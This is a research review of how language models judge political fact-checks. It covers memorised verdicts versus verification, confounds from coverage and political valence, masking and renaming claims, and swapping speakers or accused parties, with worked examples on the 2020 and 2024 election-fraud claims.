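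Newer models still have trouble with true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading social-media posts were, and tested this scoring on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. At the study's cut-off score, the model correctly classified 92.3% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true and mostly true ones, which implies an accuracy of about 88.6%. Because 90.7% of the claims were false or mostly false, always answering "false" would have been slightly more accurate, though its macro-F1 would be 0.48 against the model's 0.70.

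The full-sized GPT-5.4 put the ratings in the right order on average, with mean scores rising from 0.37 for "True" claims through 0.55 and 0.77 to 0.90 for "False" ones. This suggests that current models can distinguish degrees of truth, or at least features of a claim that correlate with PolitiFact's ratings. It doesn't show whether the model remembered the verdicts.

### Coverage and obscure facts

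Language models are better at facts that appear often in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered general trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. When they retrained a model without some of these documents, its accuracy on the affected questions fell, so the documents themselves made a difference. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern using Wikipedia page views to measure a subject's popularity. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects.

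DeVerna and colleagues' results are what one would expect if political verdicts behave like trivia answers. But text about a political falsehood may assert it, while text that mentions the capital of France nearly always gets it right. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), a study of how models respond to misinformation worded with uncertainty, found that models were more likely to classify a statement as something other than false if it was more frequent by the study's measure. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to count rebuttals of a claim separately from repetitions of it.

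*LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory, starting with well-known subjects and branching out step by step. The share of claims verified as true fell from 94.0% to 56.0% as the subjects got further from the start. The share that proved false stayed under 2%, because most of the remaining claims could not be checked against Wikipedia or other selected web pages. *LLMPEDIA* takes this to mean that the models know more than outside sources can confirm. That could be right, but uncheckable claims may also be false, so the low error rate is weak evidence of accuracy on obscure subjects. A test of obscure political claims would have the same problem.

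### Which claims fact-checkers select

According to Sahitaj and colleagues, PolitiFact looks for verifiable, significant and possibly misleading statements that are likely to be repeated and that a typical reader would wonder about. A claim that meets these conditions will often have attracted other coverage already, and it is more likely to be false than an ordinary sentence in a politician's speech. Of the 6,137 claims in the study by DeVerna and colleagues, PolitiFact rated 10% "True" and 60% "Mostly false" or worse.

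Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and another American site, Snopes, had checked between 2008 and 2023. They counted half-true statements as false. The odds of mentioning a politician were 20% higher for false statements than for true ones, after adjusting for the year, the statement's length, the time to the next election and differences between individual fact-checkers. For false statements, the odds of mentioning a Democrat were 88% higher, and the odds of mentioning a Republican were 26.5% lower.

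Chuai and colleagues suggest that many of the false statements are attacks on Democrats. On average, false statements that mentioned Democrats contained more words expressing anger, contempt and disgust. But the data include only statements that the two sites chose to check, so we can't tell from them whether false claims about Democrats are more common in public life or whether fact-checkers are more inclined to check them.

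Whatever its cause, this pattern could let a model gain points by learning that checked claims about Democrats tend to be false, without knowing anything about the particular claim. The verdict is therefore confounded with political valence (which side a claim flatters or harms) and with famous names. Five politicians, including Donald Trump and Joe Biden, appear in 39% of the statements that mention any politician. Statements that mention politicians also become more common before elections, when news coverage of every kind increases.

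### How to test coverage as a predictor

None of these studies of PolitiFact's ratings measured how much text covers each claim, so they can't show whether accuracy rises with coverage. A regression that included coverage could estimate this while holding other measured properties of the claims fixed. Saju and colleagues ran a regression on GPT-3.5's answers, with claim age, language, verdict and type among the predictors, but not coverage. The odds of a correct answer were about 10% higher for a claim made one year later, and 2.7 times as high for claims worded as opinions as for claims worded as facts.

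Adding coverage would give an equation of this form, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log₂ *F* + *b*₂ log₂(1 + *R*) + *b*₃ log₂(1 + *A*) + controls

*F* is the number of fact-checks of the same claim by any organisation. *R* is the number of documents in an open training corpus that rebut the claim, and *A* is the number that assert it. The logarithms make the equation respond to doublings, since going from one article to two should matter more than going from 1,000 to 1,001. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If *b*₁ were 0.4, each doubling of the number of fact-checks would multiply those odds by *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, which would raise an even chance of a correct answer to 60%.

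The most important variable to control for is the verdict. Suppose that 60% of claims with one fact-check are false, compared with 90% of claims with five or more. A model that calls every claim false would score 60% on the first group and 90% on the second, so the number of fact-checks would seem to predict accuracy very well, even though the model used no knowledge of the claims. Analyzing true and false claims separately would expose the mistake, because the model would get every false claim right and every true claim wrong, however many fact-checks they had. If a real model's accuracy rose with the number of fact-checks among true claims as well as false ones, a bias toward answering "false" could not be the reason.

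An analyst should also control for dates and speakers. The archive has about five claims for each of its 4,759 sources, too few to estimate a separate effect for each source. The usual solution is to assume that the effects vary around a common average, as Chuai and colleagues did for 608 fact-checkers. The analysis should also account for each claim appearing once for every model. Otherwise, 15 answers to one question would count as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

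A claim's difficulty is harder to control for. The rumour about Bill Gates's potatoes spread widely, but most adults who had read nothing about it would guess that it was false. If widely shared claims are often this implausible, correct answers that need only common sense will be attributed to coverage. One remedy is to control for the prediction of a program like ModernBERT, which is given only the claim's wording. Another is to ask people who haven't looked the claim up to guess whether it is true. Neither is perfect, because people and programs may have encountered the famous claims before.

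General knowledge about the subject is another confounder. A much-debated claim about unemployment will have many fact-checks, but the official unemployment figures will also appear in thousands of documents that never mention the claim. A model could check the claim against those figures instead of recalling a verdict. Counting the documents that contain the relevant facts but not the claim would help to distinguish the two, although someone would have to decide which facts are relevant to each claim.

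Much of the material for the regression already exists. The models' answers should be in the replication archive, *Data* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the public ClaimReview feed lists fact-checks by other organisations, and search engines for open corpora can supply the document counts. For GPT-4o or Gemini, though, these counts would be only a rough guide to the training text, which nobody outside the companies can see. Every claim in the archive has at least one fact-check, so the regression could compare claims with one fact-check to claims with ten, but not to claims with none. Even a clear result wouldn't settle every question about memorisation, because in one test on reworded AVeriTeC claims, training coverage did not explain how robust the models' answers were.

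An experiment could avoid most of the confounders. Researchers could choose obscure false claims that a small open model cannot yet judge, randomly assign each claim zero, one, ten or a hundred rebuttals, and train the model further on those rebuttals. Random assignment would balance prominence, speaker and difficulty across the groups on average. The researchers would need to do the same with true claims and articles confirming them, because a model trained only on rebuttals might learn to answer "false" more often.

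## Hiding names and rewording claims in AVeriTeC

If a model recalls a verdict because it recognises a claim, hiding the details that make the claim recognisable should lower the model's score. Lu and Setiawan tried this on claims from AVeriTeC. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims from fact-checks by 50 organisations, the latest from December 2021. Annotators added missing names, places and dates so that each claim would make sense alone. Nobody can judge "we have 21 million unemployed", for instance, without knowing which country it is about.

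### Replacing names with placeholders

Lu and Setiawan started with the 2,795 AVeriTeC claims labelled either true or false. They used spaCy to replace people, places, nationalities, dates and similar details with placeholders that gave only the type of detail. They dropped the 241 claims in which spaCy found nothing to replace, leaving 2,554, of which 819 were true. Qwen3-14B then judged each claim closed-book, once in its original form and once masked. It had to answer "True" or "False", and they recorded the probability it gave to "True".

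One of the true claims was that the American rapper Kanye West was running for US president in 2020. Qwen3-14B gave "True" a probability of 1.00. The masked version put "NORP_1" in place of his nationality, "PERSON_1" for his name, "GPE_1" for the country and "DATE_1" for the year. That left only some rapper running for president of some country, and the probability fell to 0.00. (NORP is spaCy's label for nationalities and for religious or political groups, and GPE its label for countries, states and cities.)

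| Qwen3-14B, closed-book | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Acceptance rate on true claims | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| Share of false claims rejected | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 |

Accuracy barely moved because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Qwen3-14B lost about 240 true claims that it had accepted before, and gained about 160 false claims that it had wrongly accepted. True claims make up 32.1% of the set and false ones 67.9%, so the change in accuracy is

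0.321 × (−0.291) + 0.679 × 0.091 = −0.032.

At least 15% of the verdicts changed, all from "True" to "False", and the score fell by three points. After masking, the model did no better than a program that always answers "false".

A more informative measure is the share of true claims a model accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts. This gap would be zero if the answers had no relation to the truth. For Qwen3-14B, it was 26.7 points on the original claims (42.1 − 15.4) and 6.8 on the masked ones (13.1 − 6.3). Masking leaves tone and sentence structure largely intact, so the model can't have been judging mainly by them.

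### A second model and an older control

Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with phi-4, a Microsoft model of about the same size, and its acceptance rate fell by 24 points, to below 4%. But masking makes a claim harder for anyone to judge, so they used GPT-2-XL to check how much of the fall had nothing to do with memory. Its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it could not have covered how those events turned out.

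| Model | Acceptance rate, original → masked | Change in probability of "True", true claims | Change in probability of "True", false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.1% → 13.1% | −0.279 | −0.089 |
| phi-4 | 27.7% → 3.9% | −0.250 | −0.075 |
| GPT-2-XL | 39.4% → 68.6% | +0.087 | +0.096 |

GPT-2-XL, by contrast, accepted more claims after masking. Lu and Setiawan conclude that losing information does not by itself make a model more likely to answer "False", and that most of the drop in Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate comes from remembered outcomes.

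Another possibility is that placeholders just make newer models more inclined to answer "False", which should lower the probability of "True" by about the same amount for true and false claims. The last two columns show that in Qwen3-14B and phi-4 this probability fell about three times as far for true claims as for false ones, while in GPT-2-XL the two changes were within 0.01 of each other.

### Whether the missing names show memorisation

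Names probably matter for recall. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on text with the names anonymised answered 2.9% of closed-book questions correctly, compared with 34.1% for an ordinary version. Masking random words at the same rate reduced the score only to 28.7%. It is less clear what kind of memory the names help a model retrieve.

Lu and Setiawan treat any knowledge of how events turned out as leakage. But a model could have learned from ordinary news reports that West ran for president, without having seen a fact-check. It would then be verifying the claim from remembered facts. Hiding the names blocks both this and the recall of a verdict, so the experiment can't separate the two.

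Many masked claims also have no definite truth value. The sentence about the rapper is true of West in 2020, and it was true of Wyclef Jean in Haiti for about two weeks in August 2010, until the electoral council rejected his candidacy. It is false of almost every other rapper and election. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements about invented entities as neither true nor false, and masked claims arguably belong in the same category. The right answer would often be "cannot tell", but the test offered only "True" and "False". If a model must choose, "False" is a sensible guess about an unnamed rapper.

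Sometimes the masking went wrong as well. In the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19, spaCy labeled the disease as a person, so the masked version described a vaccine "to fight PERSON_1". Qwen3-14B's confidence in this claim also fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which seems reasonable because the masked version no longer named a disease.

GPT-2-XL is too weak to separate the effect of memory from the effect of lost information. It is a 2019 model with about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen3-14B and no training in following instructions. Its accuracy on the original claims was only 60.6%, which implies that it accepted about 29% of the false claims and 39% of the true ones. Losing information hurts a model only if it was using that information, and GPT-2-XL was apparently using very little. Subtracting its change from Qwen3-14B's gives an estimated memory effect of 58 points.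 That estimate can't be the right size, because Qwen3-14B accepted only 42% of true claims to begin with.

The comparison of true and false claims has a similar weakness. Suppose a model's average probability of "True" is *a* for true claims and *b* for false ones. If masking removes all the information the model uses to judge the claims, every claim ends up at the same probability, *c*. The probability then falls by *a* − *c* for true claims and *b* − *c* for false ones. The difference between these falls is *a* − *b*, which measures how well the model separated the claims before masking. This holds whether the model had used memorised verdicts or careful reasoning about Russia's vaccine programme. GPT-2-XL shows almost no difference because it could hardly separate the claims before masking.

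Research in finance illustrates the concern about lost information. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) proposed hiding company names to stop a model using its memory of later share prices. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) masked transcripts of company earnings calls from after the models' knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o mini could not have remembered what happened next, but its forecasts of credit-rating downgrades were worse with masked text. The larger GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini showed the same pattern. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs can be bad news at a failing retailer but good news at a profitable technology company, and a model that sees only placeholders can't distinguish the two cases.

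Wu and colleagues' design would suit political claims too. A researcher would mask claims from before and after one model's cutoff and subtract the second fall from the first:

memory effect ≈ fall on older claims − fall on post-cutoff claims.

This uses a capable model as its own control, although the claims in the two groups would have to be about equally hard. Another option is a family of models that differ only in their cutoff dates. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar family. Unlike GPT-2-XL, both families were trained to follow instructions. However, the DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters, so even those with late cutoffs may have learned too few political facts for masking to make much difference.

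We also don't know how the largest current models would respond. Qwen3-14B and phi-4 have about 14 billion parameters each, and Lu and Setiawan ran Qwen3-14B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A larger model might well identify the rapper as West. Wu and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models often identified masked companies and dates from the surrounding text. A small fall in a large model's score could therefore mean that it had identified the hidden names.

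### Evidence published after the claim

Lu and Setiawan also gave Qwen3-14B documents to read, and found that these can bring later knowledge into a test too. Each AVeriTeC claim comes with questions, answers and links to sources. Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited the annotators' searches to pages older than the claim. But they used the date of the fact-check when they couldn't find the claim's date, and Google sometimes misdated pages, so later pages could still appear. Lu and Setiawan found a reliable date for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 419 of those (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim.

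They then tested the model on 2,513 claims with up to five pieces of evidence each, leaving out fact-checking sites. The model was right 78.2% of the time when given only evidence that they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% of the time with no date filter, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding. The share of true claims it accepted rose by 10.4 points.

Much of that gain came from having some evidence rather than none. The filter left 1,361 claims with no evidence, and unfiltered evidence raised accuracy on these by 9.0 points. On the other 1,152 claims, which had evidence either way, the gain was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat 3.1 points as the upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the filter also removed older pages that they couldn't date. The 3.1-point gain applies to fewer than half of the claims, so it contributes about 1.4 of the 6.3 points.

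The size of the effect depends on the dataset. In QuanTemp++, a collection of claims about numbers, 91% of the evidence passed the date filter, and removing the filter changed accuracy by only 0.05 points. Researchers who supply documents therefore need to know when each document appeared and when someone first made the claim.

### Invented names in TripleFact

Placeholders hide a name but also make the sentence look strange. Xu and Yan used invented names in TripleFact to avoid this. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite claims from LIAR2, a collection of PolitiFact claims that runs to August 2023, and add a short description of each invented name. In one of their examples, "Pfizer" becomes "VaxGen", a pharmaceutical company. (VaxGen was in fact a real American vaccine developer.)

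Another claim was that three doctors at one hospital had died suddenly in the same week after the hospital required a fourth COVID-19 vaccine. In the rewritten version, three "healers" die after their medical center requires a fourth "Zeta-19" vaccine. The added context explains what healers, medical centers and Zeta-19 are but contains nothing about the deaths. The item keeps PolitiFact's original rating, so a model can match that rating only by recognising the rumour or by judging how plausible the story sounds.

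Across 17 models, renaming lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on average, though seven models improved. The changes ranged from a fall of 9.8 points for Llama 3 70B to a rise of 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini, which had written the new versions itself. Xu and Yan report only overall accuracy, and Qwen3-14B's fall of 3.2 points would fit easily within this range, so the small average fall is less reassuring than it seems. GPT-4o mini's rewriting was also unreliable, as about 15% of its versions needed correction when Xu and Yan checked them, compared with 0.4% of o3-mini's.

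In their second experiment, Xu and Yan trained GPT-4o mini further on the LIAR2 test claims and their ratings, and the effect of renaming went from a gain of 3 points to a fall of 18. Renaming can therefore detect heavy memorisation of exact test items. Most of the unaltered models showed much smaller falls, which suggests that they had not memorised many of LIAR2's ratings. This agrees with the low closed-book scores that DeVerna and colleagues found for PolitiFact claims. Training on general news articles hardly changed the effect of renaming, but Xu and Yan did not test training on many differently worded rebuttals, which matters most for famous claims.

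Xu and Yan's estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 23% apparently comes from the same experiment. After GPT-4o mini was trained on test claims with their answers, its score on claims collected from X, with web pages to consult, rose from 0.62 to 0.85. This contamination was deliberate and extreme, so ordinary training probably inflates scores less.

TripleFact also includes 200 news items that Xu and Yan wrote themselves, half of them true and half false. They designed the false ones to fool models. In one, Russia had won its war against Ukraine in 2024 and signed a treaty. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.72 out of 1. Unlike the renamed claims, these items are about real countries and events, so each is either true or false. But no fact-checker had published a verdict on those exact stories.

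### Typos, translations and unusual word order

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, kept the names and changed the form of the sentence. They took their statements from four general-knowledge tests, not from AVeriTeC. They added typos or stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, or rearranged the words into the order used by Yoda, the *Star Wars* character.

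Haller and colleagues tested ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method asked the model whether a statement was correct and used the probabilities of its answers. Two others trained a small classifier to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The researchers trained a new classifier on each altered set of statements, so training on only the original wording could not explain a poor result. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

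To estimate how unfamiliar a statement was, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁)).

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

On simple true-or-false statements in their original form, Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with all three methods. The AUC fell as the altered statements became less predictable. It fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in a standard test as on the full set, so answering the original question correctly did not guarantee robustness.

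Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a slope, with more negative numbers meaning faster falls. They call the slopes standardised, but some are far below −1, the lowest value a standardised slope with one predictor can take, so they are safer for ranking models than for measuring the size of an effect. On the simple statements, the more flexible of the two internal classifiers gave slopes of −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that the larger model was much more fragile. But when they used the models' answers, which are the more relevant measure for a test of chatbots, Llama 3.1 70B was more robust than the 8B version (−0.37 against −0.64).

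They also asked whether models were more robust on topics with better coverage in the training data. They used low perplexity as a sign of good coverage and found no such pattern. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Topic | Perplexity | AUC on original questions | Slope | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school US history | 6.3 | 0.81 | −1.80 | 215 |
| High school government and politics | 11.4 | 0.82 | −0.92 | 26 |
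| US foreign policy | 14.1 | 0.85 | −0.61 | 22 |
| Sociology | 16.0 | 0.80 | −0.57 | 22 |

In these four topics, the more familiar text was more fragile. But the history questions are eight to ten times as long as the others, and long passages tend to have low perplexity because earlier sentences help to predict later ones. Haller and colleagues found that perplexity correlated with phrase counts in Dolma (−0.69), but they compared altered versions of one dataset, not different topics. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that more coverage automatically makes knowledge robust, but it is weak evidence about political claims. It also concerns coverage of a topic in general rather than how often people have rebutted a particular claim.

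Typos and Yoda's word order are rare in real questions to chatbots, and they may simply make a sentence harder to read. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, because these are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

### A fair disguise for a famous claim

Take the claim "The MMR vaccine causes autism." A researcher could reword it as "Some children become autistic because of their combined measles, mumps and rubella injection." The vaccine, the condition and the causal link between them are all the same, and the evidence against the first sentence counts equally against the second. Small departures from this can make the comparison unfair:

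| Rewording | Problem |
|---|---|
| Many children receive an autism diagnosis after their MMR vaccination. | True, because it no longer says that the vaccine is the cause. |
| Childhood vaccines can cause serious harm. | Much broader, and true of some rare reactions. |
| The MMR vaccine arguably causes autism. | Partly a claim about whether someone could argue the point. |
| A common injection causes a developmental disorder. | Too vague for studies of MMR and autism to settle. |
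| The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. | True, so a habit of answering "false" now costs a point. |

Someone has to check each new version by hand. For scientific claims, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tells annotators to accept changes of tone but not changes to a number, a comparison or the thing described. Under that rule, "consistently outperforms" may become "arguably outperforms". This is too lenient for politics, where "the election was arguably stolen" is a weaker claim than "the election was stolen". It would be safer for a second person to judge from the evidence whether the new version is true, without seeing the original or its verdict.

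The question, answer options and model settings must also stay the same, and the new version shouldn't contain words such as "rumour" or "supposedly" that hint at the answer. Its length and style should be similar to the original's, or the model may be reacting to those. Some answers will still change by chance. The researcher should measure this by asking the original question several times, then compare it with the flip rate, the percentage of verdicts that change in either direction after rewording.

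A matching true claim is just as important. For example, the MMR vaccine slightly raises the risk of seizures caused by fever. A test could reword this as "A small child is slightly more likely to have a fever-related fit shortly after the combined measles, mumps and rubella injection." If a model rejects both this claim and the autism claim, it may be treating any statement about harm from vaccines as false.

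Even a fair rewording has limited value for a claim this famous. If the verdict changes, it depended on the wording, but the model may keep the same verdict only because it recognised the claim.

A more thorough disguise would replace the vaccine and the condition with invented ones and supply the evidence needed to judge the claim. The invented names would need checking. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) screened its own against word lists and, for places, a geographical database and web searches. The evidence could be a study of 537,303 children in which the condition was 0.92 times as common among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated, as in the Danish research on MMR. The claim would be that vaccinated children in the study developed the condition more often, which is false. A second version would change the figure to 1.92, making the claim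 true. A model that uses the evidence should change its answer, but one that relies on the claim's resemblance to a famous vaccine scare will probably answer "false" both times.

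## Election-fraud claims with the parties swapped

Models usually recognize a claim as famous as the one that the 2020 election was stolen, even when it is reworded. Researchers can instead change which party the claim helps or hurts and check whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. There are three ways to do this.

A speaker swap keeps the claim and changes who supposedly made it. "Voting machines switched votes in 2020" is false whether a Republican or a Democratic senator says it, so the correct answer stays the same. First-person claims are an exception, since "I won Georgia in 2020" is true from Biden and false from Trump. An accusation swap changes the party that the claim blames, which makes a new claim that has to be checked separately. A real-claim pair consists of two claims that people actually made, one against each party. This avoids invented claims, but one of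 the two may have attracted far more rebuttals.

### Changing the speaker

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no source and once under each of nine attributions, such as "a person from China". With no source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics, compared with 2.6 points for o3-mini on international politics.

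Some individual ratings fell sharply when the speaker changed. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the speaker was American. Both models seem to have rated whether the statement suited the speaker rather than whether it was right.

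Party-linked sources can have a similar effect. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, summarises his preregistered study *The Argument and the Letterhead*, which collected 2,976 ratings of political arguments from five chat models and an automated evaluator. Each argument appeared under different sources in separate requests. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments on American AI policy, attributed either to CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, or to College Republicans:

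| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings by about the same amount. Instead, the source made a large difference to one argument and almost none to the other:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301.

Loi thinks the fit between source and argument is a plausible explanation, but his study did not vary fit separately from familiarity or credibility. The effect was also not universal, since the corresponding figure for GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 in absolute value on every pair tested.

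In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, removed the leaders' and parties' names, and had the model gpt-oss-20b react to each post while playing invented citizens. The model saw each post without an author and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming Pedro Sánchez, of the centre-left, or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, of the centre-right, lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal, of the radical right, lowered it by 0.19. Support fell least for Sánchez when the model played left-wing citizens and for Feijóo when it played right-wing ones.

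Swapped speakers aren't always believable. A simple keyword check found that 46% of the Spanish posts were implausible under at least one leader's name, for example because the post spoke for the government or attacked the leader's own side. A test that attributed the stolen-2020 claim to Kamala Harris would have the same problem.

These three experiments measured agreement, support or the strength of an argument. The fake-profile experiment on PolitiFact claims comes closer to testing truthfulness, and in it a poster's record of false posts moved models towards answering "false". Such a shift can be reasonable. Loi argues that the speaker's identity is evidence when nobody can check a claim directly. There is so much direct evidence on the 2020 claim that the speaker should make no difference. But for an obscure claim about a county's ballots, the speaker's record may be among the best evidence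 available, so a larger speaker effect on obscure claims isn't necessarily political bias.

A search-enabled model needs a different version of the test. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes one that swaps the "high trust" and "low trust" labels on sources without changing the evidence text.

### Changing the accused party

In 2018, an operative working for the Republican candidate in a North Carolina congressional race ran an illegal absentee-ballot scheme, and the state election board ordered a new election. Changing "Republican" to "Democratic" in that sentence makes it false. A model that accepts the original and rejects the swapped version is right both times, although a careless analyst could mistake the difference in its answers for bias.

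For other claims, the same evidence settles both versions. *New Election, Same Old Story* (Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a rumour that someone had brought fake ballots into a Detroit counting centre in a black case. The case held a news crew's camera equipment, so the story is false whichever party supposedly sent the ballots. Prochaska and colleagues coded rumours from the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that most combine an actor, an object and an action, and that the same villains, suitcases and cover-ups often recur. This makes accusation swaps easy to write, but a model could reject a swapped claim just because it resembles many debunked ones.

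Both versions need equally neutral wording. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in each of 930 German claims with a more or less loaded alternative, such as "Dreckschleudern" ("dirt slingers") for coal power plants. Six models then judged each version true or false. Judgmental words made all six significantly more likely to answer "false". A word's political leaning had a significant effect in only three models, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones.

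Asking models to be objective didn't remove the effect of judgmental words. It also moved Llama 3.3 70B from favouring left-leaning wording overall to favouring right-leaning wording on economic claims.

Part of the effect may be sound judgement. Jakob and colleagues counted "government" and "puppet government" as factually equivalent, but the second version is false if the government is not a puppet. The political labels were also uncertain, since the five annotators often disagreed and all scored as libertarian on a political test. Still, the result is a good reason not to compare "Democrats rigged the count" with "Republican officials altered the count", which differ in wording as well as party.

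### The 2020 voting-machine claim and the 2024 Starlink claim

Two well-known false claims are that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump using voting machines, and that the 2024 election was stolen from Harris through Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, or some other tampering. Changing the winner of either election would have required altering the results in at least three swing states.

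Georgia's hand count is unusually direct evidence against the 2020 claim because it confirmed Biden's win without relying on the machines' totals. The federal election-security agency also found no evidence that any voting system had deleted, lost or changed votes, and Logically Facts quotes the agency's statement in its fact-check of the Starlink claim.

The case against the Starlink claim relies more on how elections work. WFAA, a Texas television station, pointed out that the vast majority of voting equipment, including the machines that count votes, isn't connected to the internet. Officials in North Carolina and Pennsylvania told The Dispatch that they did not use Starlink to send results, though officials in four other swing states did not reply. The Associated Press reported, in a fact-check carried by ABC News, that Starlink had connected some electronic poll books, which staff use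 to check voters in, but had no part in counting votes. A test item therefore has to specify that Starlink changed the count, because "Starlink was used in the 2024 election" is true.

Check Your Fact's *No, Starlink Was Not Used To Steal The Election* (2024) came out nine days after the vote and already cited other debunkings. PolitiFact and Payne's *Elon Musk's Starlink Did NOT Play Role In Counting Votes* (2024) also rejected the claim, as did other outlets, for a total of at least eight. That is far more attention than most claims in PolitiFact's archive receive, but far less than the years of lawsuits, audits and news reports about the 2020 election.

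Reason's *Starlink Election Fraud Claims Show Dems Are Not Immune to Conspiracy Theories* notes that a sitting president and his staff pressed the fraud claim in 2020, whereas Harris conceded in 2024. This difference explains the gap in coverage.

Training data that ends before November 2024 contains no coverage of the Starlink claim. The model that Yeste and colleagues used has a cutoff of June 2024, so it can't have memorised a verdict on the claim. The claim also can't appear in the test by DeVerna and colleagues, because their archive ends in October 2024.

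Suppose a researcher asks a closed-book model about both claims in equally neutral words. Each pattern of answers has several possible explanations:

| 2020 claim | 2024 claim | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | Verification, two memorised verdicts, or a habit of rejecting fraud claims |
| Rejects | Accepts or is unsure | Bias against Republicans, or a memorised verdict on 2020 only |
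| Accepts or is unsure | Rejects | Bias against Democrats, or an operator's instruction about 2020 |
| Accepts | Accepts | Credulity about fraud claims, or a tendency to agree with the user |

The 2020 claim has many more rebuttals, so a difference in coverage could easily produce the second row but not the third. The third row would therefore be better evidence of bias, unless an instruction like the one suspected on America.gov caused it.

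Tone is harder to interpret. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats uneven hedging as a sign of slant, as when a model states facts that help one side without qualification but hedges those that hurt it. But a model might reasonably describe the 2020 claim as disproved by hand counts and the 2024 claim as lacking evidence, because the evidence differs. Researchers should also count refusals separately, because refusals caused by a safeguard can look like a political preference. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* found that Llama 3.1 refused at different rates when asked to write passages for and against claims.

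### How coverage and bias can imitate each other

Imagine a model with no political preference that correctly rejects 95% of heavily rebutted false claims and 70% of lightly rebutted ones. A test contains false accusations against both parties. Of those against Democrats, 80% are heavily rebutted, compared with 20% of those against Republicans. The model rejects

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%

of the accusations against Democrats but only

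0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%

of those against Republicans. It appears to favour Democrats by 15 points, although the whole gap comes from coverage.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose coverage doesn't affect how often another model rejects false claims, but the model rejects 90% of false accusations against Democrats and 75% of those against Republicans. On the same mix of claims, with equal numbers against each party, it rejects 87% of the heavily rebutted claims and 78% of the lightly rebutted ones. An analyst who ignored party would wrongly attribute this gap to the model knowing less about obscure claims, rather than to its partisan bias.

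### Testing valence and coverage separately

The remedy is to include every combination of valence and coverage:

| Coverage | Accuses Democrats | Accuses Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily rebutted | Voting machines stole the 2020 election from Trump. | Starlink stole the 2024 election from Harris. |
| Lightly rebutted | A false fraud claim about one county | A similar false claim about another county |

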